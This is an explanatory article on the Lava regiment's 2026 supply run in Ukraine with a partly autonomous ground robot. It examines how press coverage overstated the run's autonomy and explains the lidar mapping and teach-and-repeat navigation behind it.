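# The Lava regiment's AI-driven ground robot mission of nearly 20 km in Ukraine, 2026

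## Ground robots on the Ukrainian front and how people drive them

A ground robot is a vehicle that drives on land with no driver aboard. Militaries call it an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), and Ukrainian sources use the abbreviation NRK. Most of Ukraine's ground robots in its war against Russia are simple machines with many commercial parts. One model, the Termit, carries up to 300 kg of supplies or wounded soldiers, according to *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026) from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet. A person usually steers these robots remotely while watching video from their cameras. Software can now do part of this work. In October 2026, the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard reported a supply run of nearly 20 km in which software did most of the steering. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield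 Mission in World First* later called the run a world first.

### The kill zone

Robots took over supply runs because of the kill zone, the belt on both sides of the front in which drones can find and hit almost anything that moves. Much of the threat comes from FPV ("first-person view") drones, small attack drones whose pilots steer using the onboard camera. An article carried by Newswav in early 2026, about a commander responsible for roughly 12% of the 1,300 km front, put the zone's width at 15 km. Drones also threaten transport outside the zone. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Russia stepped up drone strikes on vehicles and railways across much of Ukraine around the turn of the year.

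Earlier in the war, trucks and armoured vehicles brought up supplies, rotated troops and evacuated casualties. Farrell (2026) reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Russian FPV drones have now effectively closed the area near the front to these vehicles. Soldiers who carry the loads on foot face the same drones, and so do robots. But a hit on a robot destroys a cheap machine and its cargo, while a hit on a truck may also kill the driver.

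### Missions and losses

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 ground robot missions in October 2026, the first month above 30,000, and published the figure on 6 November. 24 Канал's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* reproduced the ministry's monthly series, shown below, the next day. The daily averages are each month's total divided by the number of days in the month.

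| Month, 2026 | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,663 | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |

The first-quarter total was 24,543 missions. The ministry counted just over 2,900 in November 2025, according to dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026). Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for ground robots, Farrell wrote, and the vast majority of their missions deliver ammunition, food and water. The rest include evacuating the wounded, reconnaissance, laying and clearing mines, launching drones, and attacks by armed robots.

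These numbers come from a reward scheme. A unit logs each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-awareness software, and earns "e-points" that it can spend on drones, jammers and more robots in a state-run online market. Units therefore have a good reason to log every run, and some of the growth may be better record-keeping. More importantly, the figures don't show how dangerous the work is, because a robot destroyed on the way to its destination earns no points and isn't counted, and the ministry doesn't give the number of attempts.

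These figures don't include an arrival rate for Ukrainian robots, and the loss counts Ukraine publishes are for Russian machines. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares the claim in its title with the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022, a smaller number for a longer period. One count may include damaged robots and the other only destroyed ones. Both are Ukraine's own counts of Russian losses, and neither can be used as a substitute for figures on Ukrainian losses.

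The remaining evidence is indirect and points to heavy losses. UNITED24 Media, drawing on the American publication Defense One, attributed the preference for simple, cheap designs to the high rate of battlefield losses. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett called the robots "attritable", a military term meaning that an army can accept losing them. Between January and July 2026, Ukraine ordered over 22,000 ground robots and the ministry counted 86,228 missions, or about four for each robot ordered. That ratio is consistent with a fleet that wears out fast, but it doesn't measure how long a robot lasts, since some of the robots were presumably still on order or in storage in July and others dated from 2025.

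Drones are the best-documented cause of robot losses. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian positions near Lyman, in the east, and that Russian drones defeated them. Robots also get stuck, tip over, hit mines and lose their data link. The published counts don't show how many robots were lost to each cause.

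### Remote driving, step by step

In remote driving, a person steers the robot continuously from a distance. Suppose a crew has to take 200 kg of water and ammunition to an infantry position 10 km away. The operator sits in a shelter with a screen and a hand controller. The robot's camera films the track ahead, its computer compresses the video, and a data link carries it to the screen. The operator sees a crater and pushes the stick to the left. The command travels back over the link and the motors respond. This loop repeats many times a second for the whole route.

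Compression, transmission, display and the operator's reaction all add delay to the loop. At 10 km/h a robot covers 2.8 metres every second, so with a total delay of half a second it rolls 1.4 metres further before it begins to turn. Operators can compensate by driving slowly, but this keeps the robot in the kill zone for longer.

The link can take several forms:

- **Radio** is cheap, but hills, trees and buildings block the signal, and a robot's antenna sits close to the ground. Crews can extend the range with relays on masts or drones. Jammers can drown the signal out.
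- **Optical fibre** unrolls from a spool as the robot drives. Radio jamming does not affect it, but the cable can snag or break, and its length sets the range.
- **Starlink**, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, needs a terminal on the robot with a clear view of the sky. Distance from the operator then hardly matters.

Starlink is also hard to jam. In Euromaidan Press' *How Starlink made Russia's drones deadlier—and harder to jam*, an engineer with Ukraine's Azov International Battalion said that the antenna points straight up, while most jammers on the ground transmit sideways. Blocking the service over an area takes powerful, expensive equipment and disrupts many other frequencies, including ones the jamming side may want to use. The weak point for remote driving is bandwidth. According to *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*,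 an October 2025 article on Space.com, it was limiting how well Ukraine could operate ground robots at the front. Video needs far more bandwidth than steering commands, and a coarser or jerkier picture makes a ditch harder to spot.

When the link drops, the operator can no longer see where the robot is going or send it commands. Depending on its programming, the robot can halt and wait, retrace its path until the signal returns, or continue under its own software's control. Halting is the simplest choice and keeps the robot from driving into a river, but a motionless robot in the kill zone is an easy target. If the link stays down, the crew has to abandon the robot and its load or send someone to fetch it, exposing that person to the danger the robot was meant to spare people.

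### The Starlink and Starshield speed limits

In October and November 2026, Ukrainian forces found that Starlink and Starshield satellite terminals lost their connection when they exceeded limits on how fast they could move. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* describes Starlink as the commercial version and Starshield as a military product licensed to the US government.

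Ukraine had wanted an earlier limit of this kind. In January 2026 its defence minister contacted SpaceX about Russian strike drones that flew with Starlink terminals, and the company responded with a speed limit of 75 km/h, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, put the cut-off at 75 to 90 km/h and reported that terminals displayed the error message "Movement speed is too high". Ukraine also set up a registration system for terminals, with a separate secure channel for military units, The Record reported.

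The October limit came without warning. On 14 October Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, reported that Starshield terminals now worked only up to 100 miles per hour, about 161 km/h. *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited reports of dropouts at 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. *Starlink limit hits Ukraine's drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* (Marszałkowski, 2026) mentioned unconfirmed dropouts at 60 to 70 km/h. On 16 October President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a figure of 70 km/h for ordinary Starlink terminals and said that the limit hindered drone deliveries of food and water. *Zelenskyy Says Starlink Cap Affects Some Drone Intercepts and Deliveries* (EconoTimes, 2026) cautioned that the 70 and 161 km/h figures might apply to different terminals, dates or conditions. The 70 km/h figure is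 close to the January ceiling and may be the same rule.

Who imposed the Starshield limit is still in dispute. Musk said on 14 October that the US government controls Starshield and that any limits are up to the US military and ultimately the president. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes a launch analyst who also attributed the decision to the American customer. Stanciuc relayed a Reuters report that traced the order to the White House, citing two US officials, and a source told The Telegraph that Musk and President Donald Trump were both involved. Both men denied ordering the limit. According to 24 Канал's *Повлияло только на защиту*, by 29 October Beskrestnov was comparing the dispute to ping-pong, with the Pentagon pointing to SpaceX and SpaceX pointing to the US government. The Pentagon's inspector general declined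 to investigate.

Ukraine's Defence Ministry recorded a full recovery on 24 October, with stable connections at speeds above 400 km/h. But on 12 November Zelensky said that the 161 km/h cap had been back along the front for several days, and that a military review had found repeated restrictions rather than isolated faults. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026), SpaceX told the news site Axios that the service had not changed. Zelensky, cited in Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026), said the company blamed any trouble on a technical issue. Two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were still in place.

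Ground robots are slower than both limits. A supply robot doing 10 km/h is well below even the lower one, 70 km/h. The limits hindered aircraft: helicopters, medium-range strike drones, and the interceptor drones that chase Russian jet-powered drones flying at about 400 km/h. If the 70 km/h limit hindered the food and water deliveries that Zelensky mentioned, those must have gone by air too. October was also the record month for ground robot missions, although the restrictions were in force for about ten days of it. That does not rule out some effect, but there is no sign that the limits stopped ground robots.

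The episode shows how much Ukraine depends on one supplier. The Irish Times (2026) called Starlink vital to Ukraine's command and control and to its uncrewed systems in the air, at sea and on land. Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026) reports that some robots that evacuate people rely on it where no other network is available. The rule now cuts off terminals moving faster than 161 km/h, but it could be changed to a lower speed or a different criterion, and Ukraine could not find out for certain who had set it.

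Russia's experience is a better guide to what a real Starlink cut-off would do to ground robots. After Russian forces lost access to Starlink in early 2026, they could no longer run their ground robots from a distance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*. Soldiers reportedly had to walk with the machines and steer them from handheld consoles. The account comes from the Ukrainian military, which had an interest in publicizing Russian setbacks, but it is plausible because a driver without a long-range link has to stay close to the robot.

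### Handing the steering to software

A robot that can steer itself needs the link less. In autonomous driving, software on the robot steers it along a route that people choose. People also decide whether to make the run and what the robot carries. The term refers only to steering and does not imply that the robot uses a weapon.

An intervention occurs when the operator takes over the steering from the software. In the earlier example of a 10 km supply run, the software drives the first 4 km and stops at a fallen tree. The operator steers the robot 300 metres around it and hands back control. Near the end, the operator takes over again and drives another 200 metres to park the robot beside the infantry's shelter. In total, the operator intervenes twice and drives 500 metres remotely, while the software drives the other 95% of the distance.

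The same 95% could come from two interventions or from fifty short ones, and the remaining 5% may well be the hardest ground on the route. The percentage also does not show what the operator was doing during the other 9.5 km. An operator who watched the camera feed all the way, with a hand on the controller, was occupied for the whole run and needed a working link throughout, while one who looked in only when the robot signalled for help could have been doing something else.

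## What the Lava regiment reported, and when

On 28 October 2026 the Lava Unmanned Systems Regiment announced that one of its ground robots had completed a supply mission in the Kharkiv sector, in north-eastern Ukraine, with software doing most of the steering. The regiment posted the news and a video on social media, and Ukrainian outlets reported it within hours. *На Харьковском направлении НРК впервые выполнил миссию под управлением ИИ* (2026), by the Kharkiv news outlet Objectiv, quotes much of the announcement. The robot covered 93% of the 20 km route without an operator, and the operator took control on a 1.4 km stretch.

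Another robot had driven the route first and scanned it with lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The supply robot followed the 3D map made from that scan, while its cameras detected the road, the verge and obstacles. The operator could still correct its course and set its speed on individual sections.

The regiment said that operators driving robots remotely must concentrate for hours and that any mistake can make the mission fail. It wanted software to take over part of that work and to make robots less dependent on a constant data link. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground robot battalion under the call sign Matematyk ("Mathematician"), said that the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". He also said the mission had shown that autonomous ground systems were ready for real combat conditions. His own figures a month later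 made that judgement harder to accept.

### The regiment

Lava belongs to the 2nd Khartiia Corps of Ukraine's National Guard. The corps announced it in September 2025 as a battalion, its first robotic unit, and expanded it to a regiment in April 2026, according to Censor.NET's *No soldiers on battlefield* (2026). Lava flies reconnaissance and attack drones and runs ground robots. It also does its own development work, including adapting ground robots for supply missions and building AI into their controls.

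Khartiia units had reported robotic operations before. In December 2024 the 13th Khartiia Brigade carried out what Censor.NET described as its first fully robotic operation, and in May 2026 Lava used only uncrewed machines against Russian soldiers in a building in Kupiansk. After the Kupiansk operation, the regiment pointed out that dozens of planners, operators, engineers and mechanics had worked on it. Censor.NET's article also listed the specialists Lava needed and explained how to join. Being known for new technology helps the regiment compete for engineers and pilots, which is a reason to read its announcements carefully, though not to think them false.

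### From 18.6 km to "without human intervention"

The software's 93% share of a 20 km route is 18.6 km, and the other 7% is the 1.4 km that the operator drove. The figures agree, but this doesn't independently confirm them, because each can be calculated from the other. The 20 km is probably rounded. If the route was between 19.5 and 20.5 km long, the software drove between 18.1 and 19.1 km.

News outlets began rounding up the distance on the first day. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) rounded 18.6 km up to 19 in its headline and gave the exact figures in the text. LB.ua's *Військові полку «Лава» вперше провели успішну місію НРК* (2026), published three hours earlier, said in its subheading that the robot travelled almost 20 km "without direct control by an operator", although its text gave the autonomous share of the route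 as 93%. One of the first-day headlines that the news aggregator h.ua collected in *Наземний робот зі ШІ самостійно пройшов 93% маршруту завдовжки 20 км* (2026) said the robot covered 20 km by itself.

Coverage a month later left out the exact figures. The headline of Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026) described almost 20 km "with no one steering". UNITED24 Media reported nearly 20 km "without human intervention" and mentioned neither the 93% nor the 1.4 km. A day later, InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026) again mentioned the operator's role. It republished a summary of an interview Kopach gave to Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

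| Published, 2026 | Outlet or author | Distance | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October, 17:18 | LB.ua | "almost 20 km" in the subheading, 93% of the route in the text | no direct control over the "almost 20 km" |
| 28 October, 20:20 | Militarnyi | 19 km in the headline, 93% of 20 km in the text | drove 1.4 km |
| 28 October, 21:08 | Objectiv | 93% of 20 km | drove 1.4 km |
| 29 November | Mukhina | almost 20 km | "no one steering" |
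| 29 November | UNITED24 Media | nearly 20 km | "without human intervention" |
| 30 November | InternetUA | over 90% of the route | took over before dense vegetation |

In the October figures, the software drove 18.6 km of the route and a person drove the rest. The "nearly 20 km" in the November articles is a similar distance, but a reader would assume that the whole route was slightly shorter than 20 km and that nobody steered at any point.

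The claim that the run was a first also grew in later coverage. The regiment called it the first autonomous logistics mission of its kind in combat conditions, while Militarnyi wrote only that it was the regiment's own first. Before the end of October, 24 Канал's motoring section was calling it the first in the world, and UNITED24 Media later called it the "world's first reported". *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) and Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Achilles brigade and the robot manufacturer Tencore had made a rival claim to a world first.

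### One drive or two

Neither UNITED24 Media nor InternetUA dated the drive, so the video the regiment posted in November could show a later and better run. If "without human intervention" is literally true, it must be a different run, because the operator steered for 1.4 km in the October run. UNITED24 Media also linked to a Facebook reel at a different address from the one LB.ua gave for the October video.

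Neither point is strong evidence. LB.ua used a Facebook share link, which has a different address from the video it opens. The regiment could also have posted the same footage twice or re-edited it. An editor could easily turn the 93% figure into wording that omits the operator, as LB.ua's subheading shows.

More of the evidence points to a single drive. The reports from both months give the same distance and method, and both mention Starlink and evacuating the wounded. UNITED24 Media still called the mission a first, which a repeat in November would not have been. Most importantly, Kopach's interview describes one test, in which the robot drove over 90% of a supply route and the operator took over ahead of dense vegetation, which fits the October figures. InternetUA's summary adds that full autonomy is not yet possible. If his battalion had just completed a 20 km run without intervention,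 it would be strange for Kopach to talk about a run in which the operator had to step in.

The November reports therefore most likely describe the October drive again. Only a date for the footage or a statement from the regiment would settle it.

### A "combat mission" without a weapon

UNITED24 Media called the run a combat mission, but in October the regiment called it a logistics mission in combat conditions, meaning a supply run in an area where the enemy can attack the vehicle. No report mentions the robot carrying or firing a weapon. 24 Канал reported on 29 October that the regiment planned to extend the technology to evacuation and combat tasks.

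It is less clear whether the robot delivered anything. Militarnyi captioned its pictures "Testing of the autonomous UGV", and InternetUA wrote that the regiment had tested the robot in combat conditions. The run could have been both a test and a delivery, but none of the reports describes the cargo or the soldiers who received it, and all of them are also consistent with an empty robot driving a real supply route.

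The reports place the drive in the Kharkiv sector but don't include how close the robot came to Russian positions or whether drones attacked it. Newswav's article gives a kill zone width of about 15 km for another commander's part of the front. If the kill zone was as wide in the Kharkiv sector, some of a 20 km route may have run through safer ground behind it.

### Who made the software

The regiment named Apex AI as the developer. Objectiv, Militarnyi and 24 Канал used that spelling, while LB.ua wrote Apex.AI. None of them said where the company was based. The spelling matters because a US vehicle-software firm is called Apex.AI, and a small Ukrainian start-up could easily have chosen a similar name.

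InternetUA's November summary names two suppliers, "the German company Apex.AI" and the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision. It adds that the military plans to test similar products from Ukrainian companies, which suggests that Apex.AI is not Ukrainian.

The vehicle-software firm fits this description better than its American reputation suggests. Its website, *Software that moves the physical world*, offers Apex.Autonomy, which it describes as autonomy software for unmanned ground vehicles. This runs on Apex.OS, the firm's underlying software for cars, farm machinery and robots. The firm also has defence business in Germany. In August 2026 it was advertising for a *Senior Technical Project/Program Manager* (2026) in Munich to run software projects with the German armed forces and help the company expand into NATO and allied European programmes. A Ukrainian officer who dealt with the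 Munich office could reasonably call the company German.

Neither the website nor the advertisement mentions Ukraine. Nor does the firm's page for military customers, *The software platform for AI-enabled defense systems*, although it describes the software as "Deployed. Not experimental." A successful front-line run would be useful advertising there, but a supplier to a country at war may have security or contractual reasons not to name its customer. This firm is probably the developer, but neither it nor the regiment has confirmed this in these sources.

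Kyiv Post describes Farsight Vision as a start-up founded in 2023 with teams in Ukraine and Estonia. Its platform builds a continuously updated 3D model of the terrain, which people and robots use to coordinate their movements. Farsight Vision said when it announced an investment round that it would spend part of the money on automating military robots for logistics, navigation and weapon control. No report specifies what Farsight Vision and Apex.AI each contributed to the mission, though an obvious guess is that Farsight Vision supplied the 3D map and Apex.AI the driving software. The regiment's October announcement, as the first reports relayed it, credited only Apex AI.

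Lava's specialists helped write the technical requirements and ran the field tests, so the regiment was reporting on a system it had helped develop.

### What the reports leave out

The public record has the length of the route and the split between software and operator, and not much else about the drive. The reports do not give:

- the date, the time of day or the weather, although darkness, rain and fog all make it harder for cameras to pick out a road
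- the model of the robot, its load or its speed
- whether the 20 km was one way or there and back, and whether the robot survived the trip
- which data link the operator used, whether it ever dropped, and whether the Russians were jamming
- how often the operator took over
- how many attempts failed before this one.

How long the robot was exposed depended on its speed. A 20 km route takes two hours at 10 km/h and four at 5 km/h. InternetUA reported that ground robots on active parts of the front usually last only three or four missions, which is close to Ukraine's ratio of about four missions for each robot ordered.

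Without details about the link, the regiment's argument about Starlink remains untested in public. No report describes the link failing and the robot driving on. The operator may have had a clear picture throughout, in which case the run showed that the software can steer but gave little evidence of what happens when nobody can step in.

Objectiv and Militarnyi both described a single 1.4 km stretch under operator control, and InternetUA gave only one reason for the operator taking over, the dense vegetation. The simplest reading is that the operator took over once, drove the robot past the overgrown part of the route and handed back control. However, a press officer could have added up several short interventions and described them as one.

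How impressive the 93% is depends mostly on how many earlier attempts the regiment made. A first try on an ordinary route would be much more impressive than the best of twenty runs, which would only show the best the software can do. Kopach's interview suggests that the result is closer to a best run. According to InternetUA, AI can currently handle on average only 20–30% of typical routes by itself because of difficult terrain and obstacles.

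That sentence is ambiguous. It could mean 20–30% of the length of a typical route, or that the software can complete only two or three routes in ten. On the first reading, the software would drive 4 to 6 km of a 20 km route and leave 14 to 16 km to the operator, at least ten times what the operator drove in October. On the second, most routes would still need a person at some point. Either way, the October route suited the software unusually well, and a unit should not expect the software to drive 93% of its next supply run. Kopach's October remark that autonomous systems were ready for real combat conditions may therefore be true only of some roads.

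Secrecy explains some of the missing details, because the date, exact route and type of data link would help Russian drone crews and jammer operators. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the number of failed attempts, which seems less useful to Russia.

### The video and outside checks

Video can show what kind of vehicle drove, what sensors it carried and what ground it crossed, but not whether software or a remote operator was steering, because the two look the same from outside. A recording of the operator's screen would be somewhat better evidence if it displayed the driving mode, but the regiment would still have chosen which part of the route to show. Even at 10 km/h, covering all 20 km would take two hours of uncut footage.

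The robot's own time-stamped log would be better proof, since it would record the robot's positions and whether each steering command came from the software or the operator. None of the reports mentions such a log.

The pictures in the November articles do not help identify the robot. UNITED24 Media used an agency photograph from May, labelled as illustrative, of soldiers from the 22nd Mechanized Brigade with their own robot. The picture with Mukhina's article shows a robot of the National Guard's 2nd Shostka Regiment.

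h.ua listed five Ukrainian reports from the first day, and many more followed, but this coverage is weaker corroboration than it seems because the reports that give a source all rely on the regiment. Militarnyi got its information from the unit, LB.ua cited the regiment's Facebook post, and Objectiv cited its Instagram video. The introduction to LB.ua's 30 October interview with Kopach, *Ударні НРК на фронті* (2026), attributes the claim to the regiment, which it says had "declared" a first mission of this kind. No report names a journalist, another unit or an official who watched the drive or examined its data, and Kopach is the only person who vouches for it by name.

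Still, some of the regiment's disclosures make its account more credible. It volunteered that the operator drove 1.4 km, which others later left out, and Kopach gave an average that makes his own headline result look exceptional. A unit inventing a success would have had little reason to disclose either. The regiment may also have logged the run in Delta, which would be evidence that the robot arrived, but not necessarily of whether the AI or the operator steered it.

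## How a robot follows a route that another robot has scanned

The Lava regiment's method needs two robots. A special robot first scans the route with lidar to make a 3D map. The supply robot then follows the map, using its cameras to check the road ahead. The operator can still adjust the supply robot's track and speed.

The regiment has disclosed little else about the technique. InternetUA added that the robot used the map to work out where it was and drove around obstacles. No account names an algorithm or lists the supply robot's sensors. The developers probably used versions of standard robotics solutions for each step, but the details of this robot may differ.

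### Scanning the route

A lidar pulse travels to an object and back, so the distance to the object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light (about 300,000 km per second) and t is the time between pulse and echo. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) comes from an object 30 metres away. The sensor also records the direction of each pulse, which together with the distance gives a point in three dimensions. A spinning lidar collects thousands of these points in each turn, and together they make up one scan.

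A single scan covers only what is in view from one place. Ground behind a wall or at the bottom of a ditch returns no echoes, and distant ground returns few. So the scanning robot has to drive the whole route, and drones can hit it as easily as any other robot.

The regiment hasn't said who or what steered the scanning robot. In most systems of this kind a person does, so the operator drives the full route once before the software saves any work. If the operator drove the scanning robot for all 20 km and then, as in October, drove the supply robot for 1.4 km, the first delivery would take 21.4 km of remote driving, slightly more than the 20 km needed without a map. Two deliveries would take 22.8 km, compared with 40 km without a map.

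This saving depends on later runs going as well as the one in October. If the software drove only 25% of the route, which is one reading of Kopach's average, the operator would still drive 15 km of every supply run, and scanning the route would save driving only if the map were used for more than four deliveries. Fewer would be needed if the scanning robot also carried supplies, but none of the reports mentions this.

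The recordings also have to reach the supply robot. A lidar that records 300,000 points a second collects about 2.2 billion points in a two-hour drive, or roughly 26 gigabytes at 12 bytes a point. Uploading them at 10 megabits a second would take almost six hours. Software on the scanning robot can thin out the data first, but a crew may find it easier to copy the recordings once the robot is back. If the crew waits and a drone destroys the robot on its way home, the crew has no map.

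Overhead images and lidar scans could replace some of this work. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, trained software to estimate where a vehicle can drive from satellite images, aerial lidar and digital maps, using 1,130 km of human driving as examples. They tested it on seven off-road routes at two sites. Operators intervened about 85% less often than when the robot planned using only its own sensors, though this relative figure doesn't show how many interventions were still needed. Collecting overhead data puts no ground robot at risk, but the data may not show the ground under trees or a crater made since it was collected.

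### Joining the scans into a map

Each scan measures distances from wherever the robot was at that moment. To join two scans, software has to work out how the robot moved between them.

Suppose the first scan shows a post 10 metres ahead and a tree 15 metres ahead. The robot drives forward, and the second scan shows them at 8.1 and 12.9 metres. Adding 2 metres to both new distances gives 10.1 and 14.9, which leaves an error of 0.1 metres for each object. A shift of 2 metres gives the smallest sum of squared errors, so the software uses it as the distance the robot moved.

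A real robot also turns, and a real scan has thousands of points. The software looks for the rotation R and the shift t (no longer a time) that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖Rp + t − q‖²

Here p is a point in the new scan and q is the matching point in the earlier one. The expression between the bars is the gap left between p and q after the software has turned and shifted the new scan. Squaring the gaps makes one large mismatch count for more than several small ones.

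The software has to work out which points in the two scans match. A common method, called iterative closest point, starts with a rough estimate of the movement and pairs each new point with its nearest neighbour in the earlier scan. It calculates the rotation R and shift t that best align those pairs, moves the new scan, and pairs the points again, repeating until another round hardly changes the result. For a fixed set of pairs, R and t can be calculated exactly. The rotation comes from the positions of the points relative to the centre of each scan, and the shift then brings the two centres together.

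If a robot's first estimate of its position is poor, it can match the scans in the wrong place. For example, if fence posts stand 5 metres apart and the estimate is off by 3 metres along the row, the robot pairs each post with its neighbour. The scans then fit almost perfectly, but the calculated position is off by 5 metres.

*LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a poor starting estimate. The researchers built a neural network that aligns radar readings with lidar scans and tested it on six recordings of city traffic. With good starting estimates, its average error was 7 to 12 cm. When they added random heading errors of typically 15 degrees, the average rose to between 14 and 20 cm. With typical heading errors of 30 degrees, it rose to about 4 to 6 metres, more than the width of most tracks.

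Flat, empty ground causes a different problem. On a runway, the scan barely changes when the robot moves 10 metres, so many values of t fit about equally well. *Degeneracy-Resilient Teach and Repeat for Geometrically Challenging Environments Using FMCW Lidar* (2026) describes tests of six versions of a route-following system on campus paths, a car park and airport runways. On one runway route, the researchers set out fake rocks so that at least two were always in view. Even so, some trials in the series failed. Open farmland at the front could cause similar trouble, although tree lines, ruins and wrecks would give the software something to match.

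### Keeping the robot on the track

A robot can also estimate its position by dead reckoning, which means adding up its movements from wheel rotation and gyroscope readings. The errors add up too. With an illustrative error of 1%, the estimate would be 200 metres out after 20 km. A robot 1 metre wide on a track 3 metres wide has 1 metre to spare on each side, and the error would reach that margin after 100 metres. The robot must therefore keep correcting its estimate against the map or with satellite positioning.

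Correcting the robot's estimated position against the map is called localisation. The calculation is the same as for joining scans, except that the points q come from the stored map. A robot travelling at 10 km/h with a lidar that turns ten times a second gets a new scan every 28 cm. Dead reckoning estimates its position between scans and supplies the starting estimate for each alignment.

The reports don't state whether the supply robot carries a lidar or uses satellite positioning. Objectiv and Militarnyi mention only its cameras. UNITED24 Media wrote of "onboard cameras and sensors", and the Belarusian news site Charter97 used the same phrase in Russian in *Бойцы «Хартии» первыми в мире применили наземного робота под управлением ИИ в бою* (2026). "Sensors" could include a lidar, a radar or a satellite receiver, among other things.

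The choice matters because each sensor fails in different conditions. A lidar works in the dark but struggles in thick smoke and fog. Cameras are cheap, and software can match road edges or other features in their images to the map, but ordinary cameras need light. Satellite positioning works on featureless ground, but the Russians can jam or fake its signals. If Lava's robot relied on satellite positioning, this interference could make it lose its way even with a perfect map and a working data link.

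The use of a special robot for scanning is a weak hint that the supply robots have no lidar, since any robot with a suitable one could do the scanning itself. Leaving out this expensive sensor would also make sense for a unit that expects to lose each robot after a few missions. Xiao and colleagues make a similar argument for putting lidar on the robot that maps the route and a cheaper radar on those that follow it.

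### Teach and repeat

In an established technique called "teach and repeat", a person drives a route once while the robot records its surroundings, and the robot then repeats the drive by itself. Paul Furgale and Timothy Barfoot described a camera-based version for long rover drives in their 2010 paper *Visual teach and repeat for long-range rover autonomy*. According to Xiao and colleagues, researchers first proposed the approach as an alternative to navigation that depends on GPS.

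Teach and repeat works without a map that is accurate over the whole route, which is hard to make. When thousands of scans are joined into a 20 km map, each alignment adds a small error, so the map can gradually bend away from the route's true shape. A robot that only repeats the route can still follow it, because it compares its surroundings with the nearest piece of the map, which is accurate even if the far end is 200 metres out of place. The bend matters more if an operator wants to redraw the track on a satellite image, because the map's coordinates won't match the image's.

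Lava's method follows much the same sequence as teach and repeat, though none of the reports uses that term for it. One difference is that the regiment used separate robots for scanning and for the supply run, which researchers had already shown can work. *Fast and Robust Bio-inspired Teach and Repeat Navigation* (2020) describes a system for cheap robots that relied mainly on wheel movements and used low-resolution pictures to correct the robot's position. It worked even when the teaching and repeating robots were very different.

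Xiao and colleagues also used different robots and different sensors. They drove a robot around a university campus to map routes with lidar, then had robots repeat them using only radar, which works through smoke. They tested the system on three types of robot over more than 40 km in six months. On average, it kept within centimetres of the mapped route. The longest single route was 4.6 km, less than a quarter of Lava's nearly 20 km.

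In the tests, each method had three attempts at a 1.3 km route. Repeating the route with lidar worked every time, with average errors of 7 to 12 cm. The new radar system also finished every time. Six other ways of using radar for the repeat failed on every attempt, and the best got only 380 metres along the route. One reason is that the lidar returned about 14 times as many points as the radar.

These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers had trained their network on recordings from several of the campus routes, including the 1.3 km one, so that comparison doesn't show how the network would perform on an unfamiliar road. The robot's intended speed was 1.2 metres per second, or 4.3 km/h. At that speed, a 20 km run would take more than four and a half hours. The smoke test covered 105 metres.

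### When the map goes out of date

At the front, shell craters, mud churned up by vehicles, and wrecks can change a route within hours. The robot may then be unable to match its surroundings to the map. Even if it can locate itself, it may no longer be able to drive the route.

Both happened in a forest north of Quebec City, where Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation*, tested how well old maps work after heavy snowfall. A tracked robot tried to repeat a route of about 570 metres in March, using maps from that month, from January and from November. It did so once with radar and once with lidar for each map. The results for radar were:

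| Age of the map | Snow when the team made it | Result in March |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 1.07 m | the robot drove the whole route by itself |
| 44 days | 0.92 m | 91.8% autonomous; a person took over at a snowbank |
| 113 days | none | the team gave up at a sharp turn |

With the January map, the robot never lost its position while driving, but the operator had to take over because drifting snow had made the old path too difficult. With the November map, the robot could neither follow the route nor reliably match its surroundings to the map. The team steered it further along the path by hand, but the software still couldn't find its position.

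Some problems remained even with new maps. The radar scanned in a flat plane, so when the robot tilted on a snowbank, the radar's readings didn't match the map. Boxan and colleagues saw such errors when the robot repeated a route less than an hour after being taught it. A supply robot climbing out of a crater would tilt in much the same way.

The robot also appeared to underestimate its own error. With the January map, its typical distance from the taught path was 15 cm according to its radar but 77 cm according to satellite receivers. Boxan and colleagues suspected that a bias in the satellite measurements explained some of the difference.

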